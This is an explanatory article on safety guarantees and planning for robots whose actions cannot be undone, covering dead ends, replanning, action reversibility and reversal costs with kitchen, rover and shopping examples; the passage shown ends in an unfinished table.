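# Safety guarantees for robots when actions cannot be reversed

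## Safety, reachability and actions that cannot be undone

A robot that works towards a goal usually follows a plan, a sequence of actions that should lead from the current situation to the one its users want. When an action fails or the surroundings change, the robot can replan, which means computing a new plan from the new situation. Replanning lets the robot recover from many failures, but only if some plan still leads to the goal. Physical actions can permanently rule out every such plan. For example, a robot that has sawn a board too short cannot restore the board's length by replanning, even though it may have hurt nobody and broken no rule.

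Designers want to know that a robot will never cause certain harms and that it will finish its task. A robot that can take irreversible actions may avoid those harms but leave itself unable to finish. The terms for distinguishing these two requirements come mostly from the theory of computer programs, where researchers developed definitions of safety in the 1970s and 1980s, and from automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to find sequences of actions.

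### One steak, one pan, one burner

A kitchen robot has a raw steak in a pan on an unlit burner. Its *goal* is a medium steak with the burner off. A *state* is a description of everything in the situation that matters for the task, here the doneness of the steak and whether the burner is on. An *action* is something the robot can do: light the burner, turn it off, or wait a minute. A *transition* is the step from one state to the next that an action brings about. The whole kitchen has seven states:

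```
burner off   raw             medium (goal)      overcooked
              ^                ^                    ^
              |                |                    |
              v                v                    v
burner on    raw ---wait---> medium ---wait---> overcooked ---wait---> FIRE
```

The vertical arrows stand for lighting the burner (down) and turning it off (up). Waiting moves the steak one place to the right if the burner is on and changes nothing if it is off. But a thick steak may still be raw after a minute on the flame, so waiting at that stage has two possible outcomes, and the robot cannot choose between them.

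The plan "light, wait, turn off" works if the steak cooks within the minute. Otherwise it leaves a raw steak over a cold burner, and the robot has to replan. A *policy* avoids this replanning because it assigns an action to each state the robot may meet. One good policy lights the burner under a raw steak, keeps waiting while the steak stays raw, and turns the burner off as soon as the steak is medium. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses the same kind of model, in which an action may lead to any of several next states.

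The diagram leaves out most of what a cook knows, including residual heat. In *Deterministic State-Transition Systems*, Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025) defend even simpler models, in which every action has exactly one outcome, because they are comparatively easy to build and use. That is a fair defence, but a proof based on a diagram holds in the real kitchen only as far as the diagram is accurate.

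### What must never happen and what must happen eventually

A *run* is the sequence of states that the robot passes through. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides the properties one might want to prove about a program's runs into two kinds. A *safety property* states that something will not happen, and a *liveness property* states that something must happen. In the kitchen, "the pan never catches fire" is a safety property, and "the steak is eventually medium with the burner off" is a liveness property. A *safety constraint* on a robot is a condition that must hold at every moment of a run, and is the most common kind of safety property.

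These were informal descriptions at first. As Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, recalls, he made the first one rigorous in 1984, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider did the same for the second a year later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a property P as the set of runs that have it. All runs are infinite; one that stops simply repeats its last state for ever. Write σ for a run, σᵢ for its first i states, α for any finite beginning and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

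- P is a safety property if, for every run σ outside P, there is some i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is some β such that αβ is in P.

Under the first definition, a violation is permanent and happens at a definite time. If the pan catches fire in the fourth minute, a five-minute recording proves the violation, because nothing the robot does later can remove the fire from the run. No finite recording can show that a liveness property has been violated. For example, a robot could light the burner under the raw steak, turn it off at once, and repeat this forever. It would never cook the steak, but at every moment it still could, so an observer could not point to the moment at which it failed.

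A requirement to finish a task becomes a safety property when it has a deadline. "A medium steak by eight o'clock" is a safety property because a steak that is still raw at eight violates it at an identifiable moment. Practical robot trials nearly always have a time limit, so a recorded failure to finish is, strictly, a missed deadline.

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and the two parts require different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. For the good policy above, the invariant is that the steak is raw or medium. The policy never waits once the steak is medium, so every action it selects preserves the invariant, and no run under the policy reaches the fire.

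The same argument does not show that the robot ever finishes cooking, because the steak might stay raw after every wait. A liveness proof must show that progress cannot stall forever, and planning researchers often do this by assuming *fairness*. Schmalz and Jain's version requires that an action the robot applies infinitely often in the same state produce each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. Under that assumption, the steak eventually turns medium, and the policy then turns off the burner.

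*Reachability* is weaker than liveness and is a property of a state rather than a run. It holds when the goal can still be reached from that state. The robot that fiddles with its burner forever could reach its goal from every state it passes through, but never does.

### Irreversible for whom?

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) calls an action reversible when other actions can restore the original state. In the simplified kitchen, lighting the burner under a raw steak is reversible because turning it off restores that state. Waiting with the burner lit is irreversible once the steak has changed, while waiting with it off is trivially reversible because nothing changes. Reversibility therefore depends on both the action and the state in which the robot takes it, and the paper's formal definition specifies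 the set of states it applies to.

Whether an action can be undone also depends on who is acting. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, describe a rover that has to repair a power unit at an uncrewed lunar outpost. The spare module in storage is unusable, and the only good modules are in a neighbouring unit that is under power. Pulling one out permanently damages its connector. A crew could replace the connector, but the rover has no skill for doing so. Huang and colleagues therefore define an *irreversible action* as one whose effects the robot cannot undo with the actions it has. In their other example, the rover delivers cargo that locks into place undamaged, but the rover cannot take it back.

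Driving is usually one of the more reversible things a rover does, but whether a drive can be undone depends on the state, including the condition of the ground. In 2009 the Mars rover Spirit was following ordinary driving commands when it broke through a crust of sulphate that its operators did not know about and became stuck. Huang and colleagues recount that months of recovery commands failed to free it.

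The survey *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents that operate computers with agents that operate robots, and lists irreversibility among five constraints that physical work imposes. A software agent can sometimes return to an earlier point using logged pages and its interaction history. A failed physical step may deform material, use up supplies or put a tool out of reach, and it leaves no complete record to roll back from. The difference is one of degree, and Chen and colleagues note that external services and irreversible transactions can remove options for software agents too.

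An action can be irreversible without being bad. The step from raw to medium is as irreversible as the step from medium to overcooked, but the goal requires the first, so a robot that refused every irreversible action would never cook anything.

Irreversibility is also easy to confuse with the irremediable violation in Alpern and Schneider's definition. Overcooking a steak changes it permanently but violates no constraint on fire. Conversely, if a car that must never enter a cycle lane cuts through one and steers back out, it has undone the change in its position, but the run still contains the violation. If the car then reaches its destination, the run is an *unsafe success*, one that reaches the goal but violates a safety constraint on the way or leaves a hazard behind. A *safe success* reaches the goal without violating any safety constraint.

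### Dead ends and unsafe states

A *dead end* is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches the goal. The overcooked steak is a dead end, though with the burner off the kitchen is also safe and could stay that way indefinitely. Replanning from there fails because no plan exists. Whether a state is a dead end depends on the goal and on what the kitchen contains. The robot could still reach the goal if there were a second steak in the fridge or if the diner liked steak well done.

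Schmalz and Jain mark certain states as fail states, such as a self-driving car having crashed into a wall, and call a state *unsafe* if no policy can guarantee that a robot starting there will avoid them. A robot can be in an unsafe state before anything bad has happened. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) notes that a mobile robot still some distance from an obstacle may already be unable to avoid it because of its speed, its orientation or the approach of a moving object.

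A car travelling at speed v with maximum braking deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour) and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. Suppose a wall 20 metres ahead blocks the road and leaves no room to swerve. The car has touched nothing and its distance sensors all show a comfortable gap, but even with the brakes fully applied it will hit the wall at about 9 metres per second.

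Three more terms describe how a robot stays out of such states. A *safe set* is a set of non-failure states from which the robot can always choose an action that keeps it in the set. For the car, these are combinations of speed and distance that leave enough room to brake. A *fallback* is a manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill, that is checked in advance and brings the robot to a safe state if it finds no new plan. The *commitment point* is the last moment at which the robot can still safely abandon what it is doing. A car approaching the wall at a steady 20 metres per second reaches it 25 metres from the wall.

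In the kitchen, every state except the fire belongs to a safe set, because the robot can always turn the burner off. That set includes both overcooked states, so a controller that only keeps the robot inside it will prevent the fire but won't stop the steak from overcooking. An unsafe state also isn't necessarily a dead end. If the car's goal were to pass a gate 10 metres ahead, it would reach that goal just before hitting the wall.

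A designer can narrow the gap between staying safe and finishing the task by adding "never enter a dead end" to the list of constraints. This is a safety property because the robot enters a dead end at an identifiable moment and, by the rules of the diagram, cannot leave. The constraint still does not make the robot finish, since it could keep adjusting its burner forever without entering a dead end.

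Planning researchers also use "safe" for solutions that will never get caught in a dead end, as Nau does in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning and Acting*. A policy that risks overcooking the steak is unsafe in this sense, but safe by Schmalz and Jain's definition as long as nothing burns. Using "safe" only for avoiding failure, and "dead end" for a state from which the goal can no longer be reached, removes the ambiguity.

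### What a guarantee is

A guarantee is a conclusion that holds for every run satisfying stated assumptions, which usually concern the model, the sensors and the other agents in the scene. The proof that the good policy never causes a fire relied on unstated assumptions of all three kinds. It assumed that the knob always puts out the flame, that one minute never takes a steak from raw past medium, that the robot recognises a medium steak when it sees one, and that nobody else touches the burner. If the knob sticks, the proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover that run, and the kitchen may burn.

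*Sampling-based* planners generate many candidate trajectories and pick a good one, and some penalize trajectories that look dangerous. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) notes that such penalties lower the probability of failure but provide no deterministic guarantee. It contrasts them with guarantees that hold under bounded disturbances. Those guarantees do not cover a gust of wind stronger than the bound, although the robot may still cope with it.

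Assumptions about other agents tend to be the hardest to judge. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) presents a planner for self-driving cars whose view is partly blocked. Its safety argument depends on two stated conditions. The car must start in a safe state from which it can remain safe, and the sets the planner computes must include every place that other road users could reach. In practice, the planner assumes that other road users obey traffic rules when it computes those sets. This is reasonable, since a car that allowed for every conceivable movement could hardly drive, but it means the safety argument doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light.

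Huang and colleagues make different assumptions. If measurements are sound, their method guarantees that the rover never carries out an irreversible action on a false precondition (a condition that must hold before the action), whatever plan the planner proposes and however wrong the inventory records are. The guarantee about finishing the mission is weaker. With a complete planner (in the usual sense, one that finds a plan whenever one exists), execution ends either in a verified goal or in a *certified hold*, a stop issued with a proof that the rover cannot safely carry out the blocked irreversible action in the rest of the mission. The second outcome is necessary because removing the module needs permission from Earth and a refusal is permanent, so no planner can guarantee a repair that depends on that module.

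## Why replanning fails after an irreversible step

A replanning robot computes a plan, observes the result after each action, and replans if the result differs from the plan's prediction. Nebel, Dornhege and Hertle, in *How Much Does a Household Robot Need To Know*, used this method to make a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, tidy two rooms. The robot had a map but no list of the objects in the rooms. It had to find them, carry them to where they belonged, wipe the tables it had found them on, and open the door between the rooms if necessary. Planning for every possible arrangement of doors and cups would have taken far too long, so the planner assumed the most likely outcome of each action, and the robot replanned when an assumption was wrong.

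Nebel and colleagues defend this shortcut by arguing that a robot can recover from most wrong guesses in a household. They also worked out to what extent wrong guesses must be recoverable for the shortcut to work.

### When the loop is sure to succeed

*Improved Non-deterministic Planning by Exploiting State Relevance* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck) defines a *weak plan* as one that reaches the goal with some probability above zero. It may be a list of actions that works if every action turns out as hoped. The paper defines a *strong cyclic plan* as a policy that covers every outcome and can still reach the goal from every state it leads to. The good steak policy is a strong cyclic plan because it can always still cook the steak, however long the steak stays raw. A replanning robot computes only weak plans, so the question is when a series of them is as good as a strong cyclic plan.

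Nebel and colleagues say that replanning works only if execution can never reach a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. They add that the wanted outcome of each action must have a probability above zero, and that the robot must be able to observe what its actions have done. The last assumption is a strong one, because unnoticed damage is common in cooking and never prompts the robot to replan.

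The condition allows some irreversible actions. Earlier work by Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez required a fully reversible domain, in which the robot can get from any state to any other. That requirement would rule out a tidying robot throwing away rubbish, which the weaker condition allows if the robot won't need the rubbish again.

The condition is enough because the probability that the robot has still not reached the goal shrinks towards zero as it keeps replanning. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the planner always finds a plan if one exists, that no plan is longer than n actions, and that each action has its intended outcome with probability at least p. From any state the robot reaches, the rest of its current plan works as intended with probability at least pⁿ. The probability that it has not reached the goal after k rounds of n actions is at most (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ.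 With p = 0.9 and n = 10, a single round succeeds at least about 35% of the time, and the chance of ten failed rounds is below 1.4%.

This argument assumes that the robot keeps to its plan until something unexpected happens. *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (Garrett, Paxton and colleagues, 2019) shows what can go wrong if the robot instead replans after every action. A kitchen robot plans to move its base, move its arm and pick up an object. It moves its base as intended and replans, but the new plan, which is also valid, starts with another base movement. This can repeat forever, even though the planner always finds a plan. One remedy is to require each new plan to be shorter than the last, which restores the guarantee of success in a domain without dead ends.

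Garrett and colleagues tested a related rule that each new plan must keep the structure of the unfinished part of the old one. In a simulated task where the robot had to find a block and move it to another drawer, the rule alone lowered success from 52% to 40%, but combining it with a method for postponing slow computations raised success to 80%. Each run was limited to ten minutes of planning, so slow planning probably caused many of the failures, and the experiment doesn't show how often endless loops occur.

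### Checking for dead ends in advance

A designer who relies on replanning would want to check beforehand that the domain has no dead ends. Nebel and colleagues proved that this check is PSPACE-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary planning with predictable actions. The procedure in their proof guesses a state, then verifies that the robot could reach it and that no plan leads from it to the goal. They concede that it is far from obvious how to do this efficiently. Even with a complete list of dead ends, deciding whether unlucky outcomes can force the robot into one is harder still.

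In some domains, an easier test can rule out dead ends that the robot could reach from the initial state. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, call these dead ends *deadlocks*. They call a problem *invertible* if, after any sequence of actions, some further sequence restores the earlier state, and they prove that an invertible problem with a solution contains no deadlocks. From any state it reaches, the robot can return to the initial state and then follow the solution.

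To establish that a problem is invertible, it is enough to find an inverse for every action, as long as two side conditions hold:

- An action may only make facts true that were false before. Otherwise "switch on the lamp" could be applied to a lamp that is already on, and its inverse would leave the lamp off.
- An action may only remove facts that it requires to be true. Otherwise "clear the table" could be applied to an empty table, and its inverse would put a cup there that never existed.

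Koehler and Hoffmann assume that each action has one certain outcome. If a robot's actions can go wrong, it also needs to be able to undo the accidental outcomes.

Having an inverse for every action is sufficient to rule out dead ends, but not necessary. In one of Koehler and Hoffmann's examples, a tyre-changing problem, the robot can inflate a tyre but not deflate it. This creates no dead end because no goal or other action needs a flat tyre. But if the robot can stack blocks and not unstack them, it has to build each tower from the bottom up, and one block placed too early makes the goal unreachable. Koehler and Hoffmann also noticed that most of the standard test problems in planning research were invertible, perhaps unintentionally, so a planner could do well on them without having to avoid dead ends.

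### What a dead end breaks

Both proofs fail at a dead end. The robot cannot return to the initial state and follow the solution from there, because a dead end is a state from which no plan reaches the goal. The probabilistic argument requires the chance of reaching the goal to be at least pⁿ from every state, but from a dead end it is zero. If each round of attempts reaches the goal with probability r, ends in a dead end with probability q, and otherwise leaves the robot free to try again, its chance of ever succeeding is r/(r + q). With r = 0.35 and q = 0.05, that is 87.5%, even with unlimited attempts.

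Obeying a safety constraint does not restore the guarantee that the goal stays reachable. Let C be the set of states that satisfy the constraint and R the set of states from which the goal is reachable. If the constraint always holds, every state of the run is in C, but the goal stays reachable only if every state is also in R. Staying in C would ensure this only if the robot could never enter a state that is in C but outside R.

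Take a robot that has to saw a board to length without the blade ever touching a hand. The board is uncut, right or too short. Sawing turns an uncut board into one that is right or too short, and no action changes a board that is too short. If nobody is near the saw, then

C = {uncut, right, too short} and R = {uncut, right}.

The run "uncut, too short, too short, ..." stays in C forever but leaves R at its second state. A monitor that checks only the constraint would not flag it.

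### Ten steps, with and without a second attempt

Suppose that a step fails 10% of the time, that a failed attempt leaves everything as it was, and that attempts are independent. A robot that can try up to three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. If the first failure is final, it succeeds with probability 90%. The difference grows over multiple steps. A task of ten such steps succeeds with probability 0.999¹⁰, about 99%, with retries and 0.9¹⁰, about 35%, without them. If no failure breaks a safety constraint, both robots finish with zero violations despite this difference.

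Most tasks mix the two kinds of step:

| Steps out of ten where the first failure is final | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 89.2% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 5 | 58.8% |
| 10 | 34.9% |

A single irreversible step accounts for most of the risk in the second row. Allowing more attempts at the other nine steps would hardly help, because the irreversible step limits the task's success rate to 90%.

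Garrett and colleagues use a similar model in their planner, in which a failed action returns the robot to the state it started from at a recovery cost c′. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of recovery is c′(1/p − 1), or about 0.11c′ for p = 0.9. This formula is reasonable for a missed grasp, but it doesn't apply to a ruined board, which has no finite recovery cost.

The 99% figure also assumes that the attempts are independent. Repeating an action helps only if the cause of failure can change between attempts. If half of the failures come from a lasting cause, such as a worn gripper, that defeats every attempt at that step, then a step with three attempts succeeds only about 95% of the time, and all ten steps succeed only about 60% of the time.

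### FF-Replan and the problems it was good at

The best-known replanner is FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007). It is built on FF, a fast planner for problems in which every action has exactly one outcome. FF-Replan converts a problem with uncertain outcomes into one of this kind, which is called *determinization*. It then follows FF's plan until it reaches an unexpected state, when it calls FF again.

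This simple program won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, against planners that reasoned explicitly about probabilities. It was not officially entered in the 2006 competition, but when Yoon and colleagues ran it on that year's problems, it did better than every entrant. Averaged over the nine types of problem, it reached the goal in about 77% of trials, compared with about 54% for the winner.

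FF-Replan did better than the probabilistic planners partly because it was faster. Trevizan and Veloso explain in *Short-Sighted Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that the probabilistic planners could not cope with the large problems. The choice of problems also helped FF-Replan. It reached the goal in about 95% of trials in the four problem types without dead ends, and in about 62% in the five types with dead ends. The second figure was still better than the official winner's 50%, but Yoon and colleagues attribute some of that result to easy problems and luck. In many of the 2006 tyre problems the choice of route hardly mattered, and in others FF-Replan seems to have avoided a flat tyre by chance.

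Two problems from a 2004 competition come close to a controlled experiment. In both, a car drives to a destination and may get a flat tyre on the way. In the first, a flat tyre in a place without a spare is a dead end, and only one of the two routes has spares. In the second, the driver can call a breakdown service for a spare, at a cost. FF-Replan reached the destination in 7 of 30 trials of the first problem and in all 30 trials of the second. Another entrant succeeded in all 30 trials of the first problem, so the dead end was avoidable.

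FF-Replan did not account for the risk of a flat tyre because of how it determinizes. The version that won in 2004 kept only the most likely outcome of each action. A flat tyre is unlikely, so the model left it out and FF planned as if tyres never burst. A later version turned every possible outcome into a separate action. This model includes flat tyres, but FF can choose which outcome it gets and never has a reason to choose a flat. Trevizan and Veloso call FF-Replan "oblivious to probabilities and dead-ends". Huang and colleagues applied the same rule to their lunar rover and measured how often it led to a hazard.

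The later version guarantees only that each action it selects begins some sequence of actions with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal. It therefore stops once it is in a dead end, but nothing prevents it from entering one.

### What the critics showed

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked on which problems this kind of optimism leads to bad results. Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People nearby will certainly put the ladder back if the person calls out. Climbing down without it is quicker but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The blog post *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018) applies different determinizations to this example. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action assumes that climbing down always works, and chooses it because it is the shortest plan.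 A planner that treats every outcome as a separate action and looks for the shortest plan makes the same choice.

A third method gives each outcome a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, so the plan with the lowest total penalty is the one most likely to run without a surprise. Climbing down then has a penalty of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and calling for help has a penalty of zero, so the planner calls for help. But the method fails in other cases because it treats fatal and recoverable surprises alike. Given a choice between an action that works 60% of the time and is otherwise fatal, and one that works 50% of the time and can be repeated at will, it selects the first, although repeating the second is certain to succeed eventually.

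Little and Thiebaux call a problem *probabilistically interesting* if a planner that ignores the probabilities does worse on it than one that uses them. According to the blog post's summary, such a problem must have more than one path to the goal, a real choice between the paths, and a dead end that can be avoided, but not trivially. The robot must be able to lower its risk by choosing a different action, and both actions must offer some chance of reaching the goal. The ordinary blocks world fails this test because the worst outcome is a block falling on the table.

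A problem whose dead ends are all unavoidable fails it too. If the ten irreversible steps above are the only way to do the task, no planner can succeed more than 35% of the time, so replanning is not to blame for the other 65%. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, note that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. An important aim is then to find the policy most likely to reach the goal.

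The criticism led to better planners as well as better test problems. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) replaced FF-Replan's single optimistic future with a sample of random futures, whose outcomes the planner cannot choose. This method beat FF-Replan on many problems. Trevizan and Veloso point out that such a sample can miss rare outcomes, which may be fatal.

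A stricter planner by Muise and colleagues computes weak plans as FF-Replan does, but examines every outcome of every action in them before execution begins. When it finds a dead end, it forbids the actions that could lead there in the states concerned and plans again. In a tyre problem where the direct road has no spares, it takes the longer road that has them. On some problems with avoidable dead ends, it reached the goal every time, while an improved version of the sampling planner did not. However, it must consider bad outcomes in advance, which FF-Replan was designed to avoid.

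### Three ways of getting stuck

A robot that has stopped making progress may be in any of three situations, and each needs a different response.

The robot may be in a *harmless dead end*. A car with a flat tyre and no spare, for example, can stand at the roadside indefinitely without hurting anyone. Further planning is pointless unless something outside changes, such as a breakdown service arriving or someone setting a new goal, so the robot should stop and report.

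A *safety filter*, a component that blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high, may have blocked every remaining action. Suppose the person on the roof is a robot, nobody is around to move the ladder, and the filter blocks any action with a 40% chance of a fall. The robot will stay on the roof even though the goal is still reachable in the model. An engineer can test for this by running the planner, but not the robot, with the filter switched off. If the planner then finds a plan, the filter is the obstacle. The block may well be justified, but a person can examine the blocked action, and new information may make it acceptable. Huang and colleagues' certified hold covers the case in which a proof rules out such a change for the rest of the mission.

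Finally, the robot may be in an *unsafe state*, where failure is only a matter of time. In one of the 2006 competition problems that Yoon and colleagues describe, data packets arrive faster than the agent can process them, and once the queue overflows, the agent may die. It has to finish before the queue overflows, and waiting makes its position worse. With a 1% chance of failure per step, it would survive 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Replanning also takes time. The car 20 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, will hit it in one second if it keeps its speed while its planner searches for a way round. Braking at once would be better, because it would more than halve the speed of the impact.

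## Deciding whether an action can be undone, and at what cost

Checking a whole domain for dead ends is hard. A planner can instead check one action at a time, because an action that the robot can always undo never creates a dead end.

### Reverse plans

To test whether an action can be undone, the planner needs a model of the action. In the usual model, a state gives a value to each *variable*, such as the position of a truck. An action has a *precondition*, the values that some variables must have before the robot can take it, and *effects*, the new values it gives to some variables. A *reverse plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the result of an action back to the exact state before it.

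*Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility* (Chrpa, Faber and Morak, 2021) gives the example of a truck on one-way roads. After driving from A to B, the truck cannot return along the same road, but if one road leads from B to C and another from C to A, driving along both is a reverse plan. Koehler and Hoffmann's test would miss this plan because it checks for a single action that undoes another.

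An action is *universally* reversible if the robot can undo it from every state in which it can take it. It is *uniformly* reversible if the same reverse plan works for all the states in question. Write a(s) for the state that action a produces from s, and π(s) for the state that plan π produces from s. For a set S of states in which a is applicable:

- a is reversible in S if, for every s in S, there is a plan π such that π(a(s)) = s.
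- a is uniformly reversible in S if there is a plan π such that, for every s in S, π(a(s)) = s.

Setting an oven dial to 180 degrees is universally reversible, since some turn of the dial always restores the old setting. It is not uniformly reversible, because the right turn depends on the old setting, which the dial no longer shows. A robot that kept no record of that setting would not know where to turn the dial.

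The test takes much less computation when both properties are required at once. Chrpa and colleagues prove that if an action changes only variables mentioned in its precondition, it has a single reverse plan for all states exactly when it has one whose actions involve only the variables in that precondition. The precondition leaves every other variable open, so a reverse plan that needed one of them to have a particular value would fail in some states, and a plan that set one would lose its original value. For the truck, the planner can therefore ignore the packages and look for a route from B to A on the road map. If there is no route, the drive is irreversible in every state.

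The combined requirement is strict, though. If the truck may enter only free places, the route through C works only when C is free. But the precondition for driving from A to B doesn't mention C, so the drive fails the test, even though the robot can undo it whenever C is free. The planner can establish this weaker result by testing a copy of the action with "C is free" added to the precondition.

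Without such restrictions, the problem is as hard as planning itself. *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) shows that it is PSPACE-hard, and that even finding short reverse plans is harder than finding short plans. Designers tend to write general *action schemas*, such as "load a package into a truck", and want to check each schema once for all packages. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can do this in every case if the designer may describe the relevant states with any formula of first-order logic. But checking whether a schema has a single reverse plan that works in all states is no harder than checking one particular action.

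Because of these results, a planner needs shortcuts such as the precondition test, and it will leave some actions unclassified. Testing is still feasible because a designer can run the tests before the robot starts work.

### When the outcome is uncertain

*Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of reversibility to actions with several possible outcomes. In its example, an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window. Closing the door sometimes fails, and closing the window sometimes breaks it. Airing the room is *weakly reversible* because each of its outcomes has some path back, provided that the later actions turn out well. To be *strongly reversible*, it would need a policy that guarantees the return, and none exists because the window may break and no action repairs it.

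Now suppose the window can break only in a draught. If the door was closed at the start, the agent can keep trying to close it until it shuts, and then close the window safely. This policy makes airing the room strongly reversible, even though the door may fail to close any number of times. The guarantee depends on the same fairness assumption as for the steak, which is reasonable if the door sticks now and then, but not if a chair is blocking it.

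A single policy that undoes an action for every starting state is harder to find when outcomes are random than when they are deterministic. If a coin started at heads, an agent can undo a toss by tossing again until heads comes up, and likewise for tails. No single policy does both, because it would have to stop at heads in one case and keep tossing in the other.

In *Non-deterministic Action Reversibility*, Med, Morak and colleagues (2025) analysed the computational complexity of these questions. Weak reversibility is PSPACE-complete, so uncertainty alone does not make the problem harder. Strong reversibility is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm for it needs exponential time on some inputs. For strong reversal with one policy for all states, they showed only that the complexity lies between EXPTIME and its non-deterministic counterpart, NEXPTIME. As in the coin example, the obstacle is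 that the ways back to two starting states may pass through the same state, where the policy has no information about which of them to return to.

An agent without a model can still estimate reversibility from experience. In *Learning to Undo* (2025), the agent learns how likely it is to return to an earlier state within a fixed number of steps.

### The price of going back

A robot that can undo an action may still need all afternoon to do so. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, therefore give every action a positive cost and ask how much a reversal costs. For a given reverse policy, they define two figures:

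- The *best-case reversal cost* is the cost of the cheapest way back from the action's most expensive outcome.
- The *worst-case reversal cost* is the highest cost that any way back can have, from any outcome.

If the action is applicable in several states, the best-case and worst-case costs are each the maximum over those states. The best-case cost therefore assumes bad luck with the action itself but good luck during the recovery. An action is *k-bounded weakly reversible* if some weak reverse policy has a best-case cost of at most k, and *k-bounded strongly reversible* if some strong reverse policy has a worst-case cost of at most k.

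Their running example is a software agent that shops for a user. Every action costs 1, except that returning an item costs 10:

```
search   no candidate -> candidate
add      candidate    -> in cart, or no candidate (item sold out)
remove   in cart      -> candidate
place    in cart      -> not shipped, or shipped
cancel   not shipped  -> no candidate
return   shipped      -> no candidate        (cost 10)
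```

Adding an item to the cart is 1-bounded strongly reversible because the agent can recover from either outcome at a cost of 1, and the recovery cannot fail. If the item was added, the agent removes it, and if the item had sold out, the agent searches again.

To undo placing an order, the agent has to get back to a state with a suitable item in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for an item and adds it to the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent returns the item, then searches and adds, for a total of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The best-case reversal cost is the larger figure, 12.

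The worst-case cost has no finite limit, because adding an item can also fail during the recovery. Each failure sends the agent back to searching and adds 2 to the cost, so undoing a shipped order after n failures costs 12 + 2n. Fairness guarantees that an attempt eventually succeeds, but n can be arbitrarily large. Canonaco and colleagues prove more generally that when all costs are positive, a strong reverse policy has a finite worst-case cost exactly when it contains no loop that the agent can reach during recovery.

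The cost of undoing an action can have no upper limit even when high costs are very unlikely. If adding an item fails 10% of the time, independently at each attempt, undoing a shipped order costs 10 + 2/0.9 on average, or about 12.2, and the chance that it costs more than 20 is one in 100,000. Canonaco and colleagues leave averages out because their models contain no probabilities, so their rule treats a rare nuisance the same as a serious risk of endless retries.

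Part of the cost comes from requiring the agent to restore the exact earlier state. A user who only wants the money back can cancel or return the order for at most 10, without putting another item in the cart. *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) proposes a looser requirement called *rectifiability*: the agent must be able to reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, whatever else has become true. In one standard test problem, the agent cannot undo rewinding a film because no action makes the film "not rewound". But it can rectify the rewinding by resetting the tape counter, which restores everything that was true before.

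### When to ask a person

Canonaco and colleagues suggest using reversal budgets to decide when an agent may act alone. The agent may go ahead if a strong reverse policy keeps the worst-case cost of reversal within an acceptable limit. Otherwise, it can ask a person first, as when an action is irreversible or only weakly reversible, or when the recovery cost is too high or has no finite limit. The shopping agent could fill the cart by itself but would need approval to place the order.

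A kitchen robot could use the same rule. Suppose it has a glossy bar of chocolate in a cupboard and measures the cost of undoing an action in minutes. Taking the bar out takes 1 minute to undo. Melting the bar in a water bath takes 5 minutes. To undo that, the robot has to spend 20 minutes tempering the chocolate, which means cooling it in a controlled way so that it sets hard and glossy. If tempering fails, the bar comes out dull and the robot has to melt and temper it again, which takes another 25 minutes. If tempering fails n times before it succeeds, the recovery takes 20 + 25n minutes. Melting the bar directly over a flame is quicker but may scorch the chocolate, which can't be undone.

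| Action | Best-case reversal cost | Worst-case reversal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bar out of the cupboard | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Melt it in a water bath | 20 minutes | No finite limit |
| Melt it over a flame | Not reversible | Not reversible |

With a five-minute limit, the robot would take out the bar and ask before melting it either way. It would do the same with a one-hour limit, since three attempts at tempering take 70 minutes. But if each attempt independently has a one-in-five chance of failing, the robot needs a third attempt in only 4% of cases. A person asked for approval would want to know that figure, which the worst-case cost doesn't include.

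### Results on benchmark problems

Canonaco and colleagues tested 1,871 actions from 20 standard planning domains. One of these, the air-travel domain ZenoTravel, supplied 740 of the actions and nearly all of the recovery loops, so the table also gives counts without it.

| Result | All domains | Without ZenoTravel |
|---|---|---|
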